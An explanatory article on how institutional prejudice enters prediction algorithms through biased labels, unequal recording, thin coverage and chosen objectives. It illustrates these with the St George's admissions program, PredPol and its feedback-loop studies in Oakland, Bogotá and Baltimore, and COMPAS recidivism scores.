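# How human prejudice enters algorithms through data and objectives

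## How past decisions become a prediction rule

Algorithmic discrimination, which much of the literature calls algorithmic bias, is unjustified unequal treatment of groups of people through a computer program. These programs mostly make predictions. Police forces use them to estimate where crime will happen, hospitals to find patients who will need extra care, landlords and lenders to judge who will pay, and transport agencies to forecast who will travel where. An algorithm here is a procedure that takes records of past cases and produces a rule for scoring new ones. If the institution that kept the records treated some groups worse than others, the rule can repeat that treatment, even when nobody who works there now wants it to.

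Institutions often adopt such rules in the hope of reducing prejudice. This hope is reasonable, because a formal rule rests on evidence and leaves less room for one interviewer's dislikes. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) acknowledged this to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but called it "dangerously naïve" to expect data to remove human bias automatically. They argued that much present-day inequality comes from entrenched routines and the lasting effects of earlier discrimination. This is usually called institutional or structural discrimination, meaning disadvantage that the normal working of institutions produces even when no individual is prejudiced. Disparate impact, a related idea in US law, is an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

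### From a purpose to a decision

Barocas and Selbst use the example of an employer who wants software to sort job applications. The employer wants "good" employees, but nobody can measure goodness directly, so someone has to replace it with a recorded quantity, such as monthly sales, a supervisor's rating, or the number of months before a worker quits. The true outcome is what the employer wants to know, and the label is the recorded result that the algorithm will predict. Reasonable people will disagree about which label to use, and each choice can help or hurt a protected group to a different degree. According to the lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), the right specification in data mining generally is "frequently not obvious", and the data miner has to settle it.

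Next the employer gathers training data, the past cases from which the algorithm will derive its rule. Somebody decides which years, branches and job titles to include. The data also reflect earlier decisions by other people about whom to hire, what to write in each file and what to leave out.

The employer also chooses features, the information about each applicant that the algorithm may use. Some features are proxies, variables that stand in for something else. A feature can be a proxy for race, just as a label can be a proxy for the true outcome. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that built a tool to predict which workers would quit. It found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance could also track race, so Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Features can also be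 too coarse. The reputation of an applicant's university is easy to look up but is a poor indicator of skill, and employers who rely on it will misjudge capable people from groups that attend prestigious universities less often.

Then comes the fitting. Write $x_i$ for the features of past employee $i$ and $y_i$ for the label, say 1 if the employee stayed two years and 0 if not. The algorithm searches for the rule $f$ that makes its errors on the past cases as small as possible, for instance by minimising

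$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

This quantity is the objective, which the programmer sets the algorithm to minimise or maximise. Given enough cases and a flexible enough rule, each new applicant receives the average label of past people with the same features. If 70% of them stayed two years, the score is 0.7. The formula does not include the true outcome. It also contains a judgement that is easy to miss, since it gives every person's error the same weight and treats a score that is too high as just as bad as one that is too low by the same amount.

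The employer turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, for example by interviewing everyone who scores above 0.6. The right threshold depends on how many interviews the firm can conduct and whether it considers a wasted interview worse than missing a good candidate. People then act on the result or override it, which creates new records that may become training data for the next version.

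Before using the rule, a careful developer tests it on past cases held back from the fitting. One common test is for calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Among applicants with a score of 0.7, about 70% of women and about 70% of men should turn out to stay. Another important number is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Both measures are limited because developers nearly always have only the label to compute them from.

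### Four routes for prejudice

Prejudice enters a prediction rule most directly when a biased past decision serves as the label. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, and the label is "hired", the algorithm will learn that these degrees predict rejection and give lower scores to new applicants who hold them. Performance ratings have the same weakness. If supervisors rated disabled workers lower than others for equally good work, the data does not show which ratings were unfair.

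Unequal recording works differently because the label refers to a real event, such as a worker's error or a resident's offence. But the institution watches some people more closely than others, so it records a larger share of their errors or offences. Arrest records are the standard example. Even if every entry were accurate, the records would still mislead about how often different groups offend.

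Coverage is unequal when some groups have few cases in the data. An employer that rarely hired older workers has few examples of older workers who did well. If those few had different credentials from their younger colleagues, the algorithm has little basis for valuing those credentials. The employer also doesn't know how rejected applicants would have performed. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for this problem, where outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. As Birhane explains in the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, minimising total error makes the effects of thin coverage worse. Suppose 90% of the cases come from a majority group. A rule that is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority has an overall error of 7.5%. A rule that is wrong about 8% of the majority and 10% of the minority has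 an overall error of 8.2%. Minimising total error therefore selects the first rule, although its error rate for the minority is three times as high.

The choice of objective can do harm even when the records are complete and accurate. Because turnover is expensive, a firm might predict how long people will stay, but this penalises anyone whose circumstances make staying harder, however well they work. A health system makes a similar substitution when it predicts medical bills as a measure of illness. Birhane notes that critics object to the slogan "bias in, bias out" partly because it blames only the data and leaves out the choices people make in building and using the model.

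The four routes need different repairs. More data of the same kind about older workers would help with coverage, but it would not correct a biased rating or a badly chosen objective.

A harder case arises when the label is sound, the records are fair and the feature does predict the outcome. Commuting distance may be an example. Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". They put proxies of this kind in the second group, because the model is accurate about a world in which earlier discrimination determined who lives near the jobs. They doubt that disparate impact law can deal with this cleanly, since a court would mostly ask whether the predicted trait matters enough to the job. Better measurement doesn't resolve the problem, because there is no measurement error to correct.

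### Twice the risk, with no error in sight

An invented example shows why unequal recording is so hard to catch. Two groups, A and B, have 10,000 people each. In each group 1,000 people commit an offence in a given year, so the true base rate is 10% in both. The police record 60% of the offences in group A and 30% of those in group B. Assume that they never record an offence that did not happen, and that nobody offends twice. For each group,

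$$\text{recorded rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share recorded},$$

which gives $0.10 \times 0.60 = 6\%$ for A and $0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\%$ for B. The files hold 600 offenders from one group and 300 from the other.

An algorithm fitted to these files gives members of A an average score of 6% and members of B an average of 3%, so group A looks twice as risky. If the features contain no information except group membership, and the police give extra attention to everyone who scores above 5%, they will give it to all of A and none of B.

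Suppose the rule is tested on new records from the same police force. The police recorded offences by 6% of the people who scored 6% and by 3% of those who scored 3%, so the rule is perfectly calibrated against the label. Against the true outcome, it is too low by four percentage points for A and seven for B, but no one can see this from the records. Barocas (2019) notes in his slides, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, that training data "serve as ground truth", so a model built on tainted examples looks good under standard evaluation.

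Deleting group membership from the features may change nothing. If A and B live in different streets and the algorithm has addresses, it will still predict 6% for A and 3% for B. If no feature separates the groups, everybody scores 4.5%, the average over both, and the groups are correctly scored as equal. But an auditor who checks this second rule against the records will find that it underestimates A (4.5% against 6%) and overestimates B (4.5% against 3%). The auditor would therefore reject it and accept the first rule, which wrongly predicts a difference between the groups.

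A larger sample doesn't help either. Data on ten million people would only make the estimates of 6% and 3% more precise. The records don't reveal the true offending rates, because different combinations of offending and recording rates would produce the same records. Group A might offend at 20% with 30% of offences recorded, and B at 5% with 60% recorded. Or the police might record every offence, in which case A would offend twice as often as B. The records therefore can't prove whether the groups offend at different rates. That requires evidence from outside the recording system, such as a survey that asks people about offences whether or not the police know of them.

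### St George's Hospital Medical School

A London medical school ran a test of this kind in 1979, using past decisions instead of police records. Its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, was among the staff who assessed written applications and rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the assessors chose and wrote a program to mimic them, hoping to save time and treat applicants more consistently. As in modern machine learning, there was a label (the assessors' grades) and an objective (agreement with the assessors), but Franglen adjusted the rules by hand.

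*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, puts the program's correlation with the panel's gradings at 90–95% by 1979. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered the effect of this in late 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter the same application first as a white man's, which scored 19, and then as a non-white woman's, which scored 37. The higher score meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum instead describes the penalties as deductions, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for women. The two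 accounts differ on the direction of the scale, but the deductions add up to 18 points, the same as the gap between Collier's two scores.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced British race relations law. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Roughly 70% of interviewed candidates received an offer, so these applicants could have lost some 40 places a year if they had fared like the others.

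Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The high correlation supports them, but it also means that the program was no improvement on the panel. Testing the program against the panel could not have exposed the bias, because the panel was biased too. The school's intake gave little sign of discrimination either, since 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Detecting discrimination would have required the same figure for applicants, so the commission recommended that the application form ask about racial origin.

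Automation turned the habit into a written rule with a number attached, which gave the commission unusually concrete evidence. It also gave the habit some authority. Many staff did not know what the program contained, a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong, and when the administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

### Earlier and later accounts of the idea

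Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had already argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that the computer arrived "just in time" for large American organisations after the Second World War, because it saved social and political structures that might otherwise have had to change. The blog essay *Computer power conserves power* (2021) reproduces the passage. In an interview with ben-Aaron (1985), *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, he described helping to design a computer system for the Bank of America about 25 years earlier, when banks faced a flood of cheques. The banks might otherwise have had to decentralise, but computers let them carry on as before, and he called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". Weizenbaum was writing about the organisation of power, not about race or sex, and nobody can check what the banks would have done without computers.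 St George's still fits his argument well, because the school had too many applications for its staff to read, and the program let it cope without asking whether the staff were choosing fairly.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the first widely used classification of bias in computer systems in 1996. They called a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly, which excludes random faults and systematic but harmless ones. They sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias from the setting in which people use the system. One of their examples of preexisting bias was a program that correctly applied the British Nationality Act of 1981 and so reproduced an unfair rule in the law, under which a man counted as the father only of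 his legitimate children.

St George's is preexisting bias in the same sense, and so are most cases of biased labels and unequal recording. Thin coverage can be preexisting or emergent, depending on whether the institution had shut a group out from the start or later applied the system to people it was not built for. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which Barocas and Selbst first posted in 2014, brought the analysis to machine learning and employment law. By then the rules no longer had to come from someone like Franglen, who could have said what they were, because an algorithm could find them in the records.

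## Crime prediction by place: police records and the loop they create

Police forces use prediction software to decide where to patrol. The program uses past incidents to rank small areas of a city by how many incidents it expects during the next shift, then gives officers a map of the top few. Officers patrol those areas when they have time, and the force hopes their presence will deter crime. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest US forces had adopted or were exploring predictive systems, including ones that score individuals. For place-based systems, the true outcome is crime and the label is an entry in the police database. The difference between the two depends partly on where the police have already been.

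### How a crime becomes a record

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separate reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. A burglary victim may call the police, but drug possession usually has nobody to report it, so it reaches the database mainly when an officer finds the drugs. Across all crimes, *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of recorded incidents that come from victims or witnesses at around 80%, and the share from police on the scene at about 6%.

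Where police patrol skews which crimes they discover. Isaac describes how New York police shifted marijuana enforcement in the 1990s from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Marijuana use is unlikely to have grown twentyfold in nine years, but a program trained on those arrests would have identified a large new crime problem in the housing projects.

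Reporting habits skew the other entries. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a federal survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. People report more often when they are older, when the offender has a weapon and when someone is hurt. The police also influence reporting. Isaac cites an analysis of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts. Officers then decide whether to record a complaint, and research in Kensington found that they accepted complaints from middle-class residents more readily than those from the white working class.

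One American study found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. A program that relies on victims' reports could therefore overstate crime in some Black neighbourhoods and understate it in others.

### PredPol's formula

PredPol, the best-known of these products, came out of research by professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, and went on sale in 2011. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. The reasoning is that burglars return to streets they know and that one gang shooting provokes another, so an incident temporarily raises the chance of more incidents nearby. The software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and calculates for each box $r$

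$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)} .$$

Here $\lambda_r(t)$ is the number of incidents per day that the program predicts in the box at time $t$, and $\mu_r$ is the box's steady background rate. The sum runs over all earlier incidents in the same box, at times $t_i$. Each one adds an aftershock that starts at $\theta\omega$ and decays at rate $\omega$. The aftershock's total size, $\theta$, is the average number of further incidents that one incident sets off.

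In a box with a background rate of 0.05, or one incident every 20 days, and with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$, a burglary immediately raises the expected rate from 0.05 to 0.07. About half of the increase remains after a week, and almost none after a month. The program estimates how likely it is that each past incident was an aftershock of an earlier one, uses those estimates to recalculate $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

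PredPol's founders called the formula race-neutral because it contains no information about residents. It also doesn't account for how likely an incident was to be recorded. If two boxes have the same amount of crime but the police record twice as large a share of it in one, the forecast for that box will be about twice as high, as with groups A and B in the invented example.

### The Oakland simulation

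Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and William Isaac studied how much this matters in a real city. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug use because a national health survey asks people about it directly. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), they built a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, and used the survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each small square of the city.

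Police drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters. The survey-based estimates showed drug use spread across the city, roughly in line with population.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. The algorithm reproduced the pattern already in the records, with no feedback involved.

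A feedback loop occurs when an algorithm's decisions shape the data it is next trained on. To create one, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the incidents observed in every flagged square and fed the larger numbers back into the algorithm. Relative to the rest of the city, the predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose well above its level with the original data. Because they chose the 20% figure themselves, the exercise shows the direction of the loop's effect but not how large it would be in practice.

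PredPol replied that it does not use arrests or drug offences. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac answered that their data included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest, and that they chose drugs because an independent measure existed. PredPol's position was also less firm than its reply implied, since its lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the company could predict for the San Francisco police, in emails from 2012 and 2013 that Isaac cites.

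Other critics pointed out that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live poorly represents where drug crime happens. Lum and Isaac replied that about 65% of the Oakland incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This fairly defends the estimates as approximations, though street drug markets could still explain part of the clustering. The loop doesn't depend on the map of users, since it starts from whatever the police have recorded.

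Evidence about what officers do in flagged areas is a stronger objection to the feedback loop. Akpinar and her co-authors describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made about 20,000 hot-spot patrols and only four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. If patrols deter crime and discover very little, they add almost nothing to the database, and the loop is weak. Drug enforcement is close to the worst case because officers discover most of the incidents, while the risk is much lower for burglary.

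### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues worked out the long-run effect of such a loop using a model with one police officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds $n_A$ red balls for the incidents on record in area A and $n_B$ black balls for those in area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. The officer discovers an incident with probability $\lambda_A$ in A or $\lambda_B$ in B, and after a discovery adds another ball of the same colour. The officer adds no ball for the other area that day, because no one is there to discover incidents. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

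Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, so the right split is 50–50. If 62% of the balls are red, A gets 62% of the patrols and, on average, 62% of the new balls. The new records therefore support the existing split, whatever it is. Chance moves the share around at first, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and eventually the share settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share of red is a random draw from the distribution

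$$\text{Beta}(n_A, n_B),$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the draw averages 61.6% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The officer would spend about three days in five in area A forever, and no amount of further patrolling would reveal that the areas are the same.

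Now let the crime rates be 10% in A and 11% in B. When the officer adds a ball, the probability that it is black is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B} .$$

From an even start this is $0.11/0.21$, or 52.4%, which is exactly B's share of crime. But the urn doesn't stop there. Once 52.4% of the balls are black, B gets more patrols, and 54.8% of new balls are black. If $x$ is the share of red balls, its average movement has the same sign as

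$$(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\,x(x-1) = 0.01\,x(x-1),$$

which is negative for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The share of red keeps falling towards zero, and every patrol ends in area B.

This can take extremely long when the rates are so close. In this urn, the ratio of red to black balls halves only after the number of black balls has grown about 2,000-fold, and no police force would operate long enough for that to happen. The change is faster when the gap between the areas is larger. It is also faster when the memory is shorter, because old records then stop preserving the earlier split.

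The Oakland data have a larger gap. Ensign and colleagues took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and used Lum and Isaac's estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day as the true rates. The correct share of patrols for the busier area is

$$\frac{3.69}{3.69 + 2.82} = 56.7\% .$$

Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to reflect PredPol's training on a limited window of recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier area's share converged on 100%. The error came entirely from where the simulated officers looked, since they were not prejudiced and found crime at its true rate wherever they went.

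Real databases also contain incidents that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is there. Suppose reported and discovered incidents have equal weight and residents report at the true rate. The urn settles when A's share of the balls equals its share of the new ones:

$$x = \frac{(1+x)\lambda_A}{(1+x)\lambda_A + (2-x)\lambda_B} .$$

With rates of 10% and 11%, area B ends with 53.6% of patrols when it should have 52.4%. In the Oakland example, the busier area ends with 59.9% when it should have 56.7%. In the urn model, an error of about three percentage points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one place, but Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the allocation is still wrong. When they simulated PredPol itself, its forecasts remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

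### The repair

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model by discarding some of the discovered incidents. After finding an incident, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball has the other area's colour. The probability of adding a red ball is then $x\lambda_A(1-x)$, and the probability of adding a black ball is $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so the officer adds red and black balls in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ regardless of how patrols are divided.

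Suppose two areas, A and B, have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to A, and officers discover 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The rule discards 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. Reported incidents need no such correction because they do not depend on where officers patrol.

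A police force could apply this rule to the data it feeds into PredPol without changing the software. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the repaired forecasts for Oakland varied widely around the correct share of 56.7%.

The repair corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. It assumes that officers on patrol discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to the true crime rate. If A and B have the same amount of crime but officers search people twice as readily in A, they will discover twice as much crime there. The repaired urn will then settle on sending two-thirds of patrols to A, when half would be right. Ensign and colleagues call proportional discovery and reporting one of their most crucial assumptions and accept that the repair may fail without it.

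### Bogotá: victims' reports as the only data

PredPol and other vendors say they rely on crimes that victims report, which would remove most of the loop. Akpinar and her co-authors tested whether relying on these reports would also remove the bias. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes the results by district. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

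The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted incidents at random until each district's reporting rate matched the real one. They trained a model much like PredPol's on about four years of these data and used it to select the 50 square kilometres with the most expected crime on each of 189 days. The simulation included no crime discovered by police, so it had no feedback and no prejudiced patrols.

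A model trained on all crimes, reported or not, predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district, but a second model trained only on reported crimes did not. Usaquén had the city's highest rate of victims and lowest reporting rate, and the second model predicted on average only 20% of its true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, a district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past incidents did about as badly, so the problem is not limited to PredPol's formula.

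Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This mostly restored the right number of hot spots per district but often put them in the wrong squares, because it scales up every square in a district equally, whereas the missing reports are spread unevenly. A full correction would need a separate survey in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes the more modest step of comparing each area's records with those of similar areas and flagging the ones that look unusual, and states that a difference between similar areas is not an estimate of missing crime.

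Using reported incidents weakens the loop because the reports do not depend on patrols, but it makes the forecast depend on people's willingness to call the police. Areas where people trust the police least may therefore get too little protection, which is also a form of unequal treatment.

### Six million real predictions

The Oakland and Bogotá studies were both simulations. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published an analysis of forecasts that PredPol had sent to police forces. Gizmodo, another news site, had found them on an unsecured cloud server. The journalists removed forecasts from outside the period when each agency used the software, which left 5.9 million for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and early 2021. They matched these with census data for block groups, which usually contain 600 to 3,000 people.

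In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted 5% of block groups had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a larger share of white residents. In 27, low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted areas. One block group of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in under two years. The company blamed the local police for setting up too many shifts.

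The pattern was common but fairly weak, with a median correlation of 0.16 between predictions and the Black share of residents and −0.26 for the white share. Ten jurisdictions did not follow it, in some cases because the software had flagged shopping-centre car parks in affluent areas. The data also undercut the claim that PredPol avoided predicting drug crime, since police in Piscataway, New Jersey, had received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. The company said it advised against such predictions but let agencies decide.

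PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, argued that an area got more patrol boxes because its residents reported more crime. Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, objected that the journalists had not tried to check whether the predictions were right. The Markup had acknowledged that it could not test this. The objection matters because the figures would look the same if the software had correctly located burglaries in poor neighbourhoods, where residents might want more patrols. But comparing the predictions with later police records would not have shown whether they were right, for the reason Bogotá illustrates. The analysis shows who lived in the areas PredPol flagged, but not how much of the disparity came from crime and how much from recording.

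It also does not show what officers did with the predictions. Almost every agency refused to release data on this. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, and The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the places that supplied arrest data. A loop requires officers to follow the predictions, and in some departments they may have ignored them.

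### The Los Angeles trial

A field trial in Los Angeles offers better evidence on arrests. It ran in three police divisions from November 2011 to January 2013 and targeted reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes, and officers were randomly assigned one of the two sets. They did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen it. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's boxes with arrests on days when they used the analyst's. PredPol's founders were among the researchers and had an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly hard to skew.

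The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, for instance from 102 to 208 in the Southwest division. Recorded crime in the boxes was also much higher on those days, because the algorithm was better at picking places where crime would occur. Arrests per recorded crime stayed about level in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%.

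There were few arrests inside the boxes, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference. In the Southwest boxes, there were 71 arrests of Black people on analyst days and 158 on algorithm days, while arrests of white people stayed at six. Black people made up 70% of arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result isn't strong evidence that the two shares were equal.

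The comparison also doesn't show whether the analysts' maps were fair. Brantingham and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. Because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same streets, incidents from both went into the same records. A loop that built up over months would have affected both maps, and the trial could not have detected it. The trial does support a narrower claim that PredPol's critics should accept, which is that over a few months of predicting property crimes that victims report, replacing analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests measurably more unequal by race.

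### Baltimore and the older methods

Without the software, a police force would usually use a hot-spot map, which smooths recent incidents to show where crime has been dense. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used data from Baltimore to compare PredPol with two such maps, one drawn from a month of data and the other from a longer history.

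Researchers simulated 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019, using real crime records. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood, and the next day's forecast used the crimes officers had detected. The researchers ran eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents' reports were included, and whether the simulation covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

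On average, PredPol did better than the maps. It was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, measured by the share of crimes that officers detected. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by their share of police, and in six by police relative to crime. But PredPol's patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the map with the longer history. By the last day, the longer-history map was the most accurate method in six settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was the better choice over the period they simulated but might not remain so.

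The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data covered. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used data on all crimes. In the second case, the areas it over-policed most often included Canton and Mount Vernon, which are mainly white. A feedback loop amplifies existing differences, so it will disproportionately harm Black residents only where recorded or actual crime rates are already higher in their neighbourhoods.

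That qualification limits what the Baltimore simulation can show about prejudice. The simulation treated police records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate. "Over-policed" therefore means that an area had more police than its recorded crime would justify. If Baltimore's police had recorded more of the crime in Black areas, the simulation would have treated that difference in recording as a real difference in crime. It also left out deterrence. The simulation is useful for comparing how different methods behave in a loop, but it cannot show that PredPol would be fair to Black residents of the actual city.

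People can create the loop without any software. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) gave 182 Colombian police captains the number of reported crimes in two invented neighbourhoods and let them see the reporting rates. Captains identified the neighbourhood with more crime 77% of the time when it also had more reports, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates to get the right answer. In a version where their choices raised later reporting rates, 37% of captains kept over-predicting crime in the same place. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not help on average, because the captains who most needed its advice overrode it.

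### Where police forces use it now

Many American police forces have stopped using PredPol. Los Angeles stopped in April 2020, and of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 no longer used it. Their reasons concerned usefulness more than fairness. The police chief in Piscataway called it a "useless tool", and West Springfield, Massachusetts, saw no point in paying to learn about a shoplifting problem it already knew it had. Only the police in Elgin, Illinois, directly expressed concern about the racial and income disparities.

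PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Wired reported in 2023 that the company was closing and that SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, was hiring its engineers and acquiring patents. SoundThinking already owned a competing patrol-planning product, so forecasting by place stayed on the market. In 2026, Semsar and colleagues wrote that Baltimore's police had used predictive tools since about 2018, and urged the city to run local simulations before relying on one.

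In Britain, Kent Police took part in early field experiments with PredPol. Amnesty International UK's report *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 British forces had used some form of prediction or profiling by place, and that 11 had used tools aimed at individuals. Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that these systems send officers back to poor and racially diverse areas that the police already watch heavily. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime, and that visible patrols in hot spots deter violence and make people feel safer. The Pittsburgh trial gives some support to the deterrence claim. But the areas with the most reported crime are not always those with the most crime, and British forces would need very local victim surveys to measure the difference.

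## Risk scores for individuals: rearrest data and unequal errors

Courts, jails and probation services use recidivism scores, which estimate the risk that someone already facing a charge or serving a sentence will commit another crime. American officials consult these scores when they set bond, decide whom to release before trial, plan supervision and, in some states, choose a sentence. The most studied example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe first developed in 1998. These tools are meant to predict reoffending, but the label they usually use is a new arrest.

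### How COMPAS produces a score

Defendants answer some of the questionnaire's 137 items, and others come from criminal records, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of the items measure needs, such as help with drug use or housing, and have no effect on the risk score (equivant is Northpointe's current trading name). Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but kept the exact calculation secret.

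COMPAS turns each person's raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a norm group of other offenders. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes norms drawn from more than 30,000 assessments in 2004 and 2005. A score of 4 means that about 30% of the norm group scored lower and 60% scored higher. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

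A score of 8 on this scale means that a person ranks above roughly 70% of the norm group, but a judge could easily misread it as an 80% chance of reoffending. Each agency chooses its own norm group, so the same answers can produce a different score in another county.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

COMPAS's makers want to predict whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years, but nobody has a full record of offences. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, usually by arresting someone. A defendant who burgles a house and is not caught therefore appears in the data as someone who did not reoffend.

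As with crime prediction by place, the chance that an offence enters the records differs between neighbourhoods and groups. One study measured drivers' speeds from the movement of their mobile phones and found that speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods where speeding was equally common. Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. Patrols that follow old arrest records can widen such differences.

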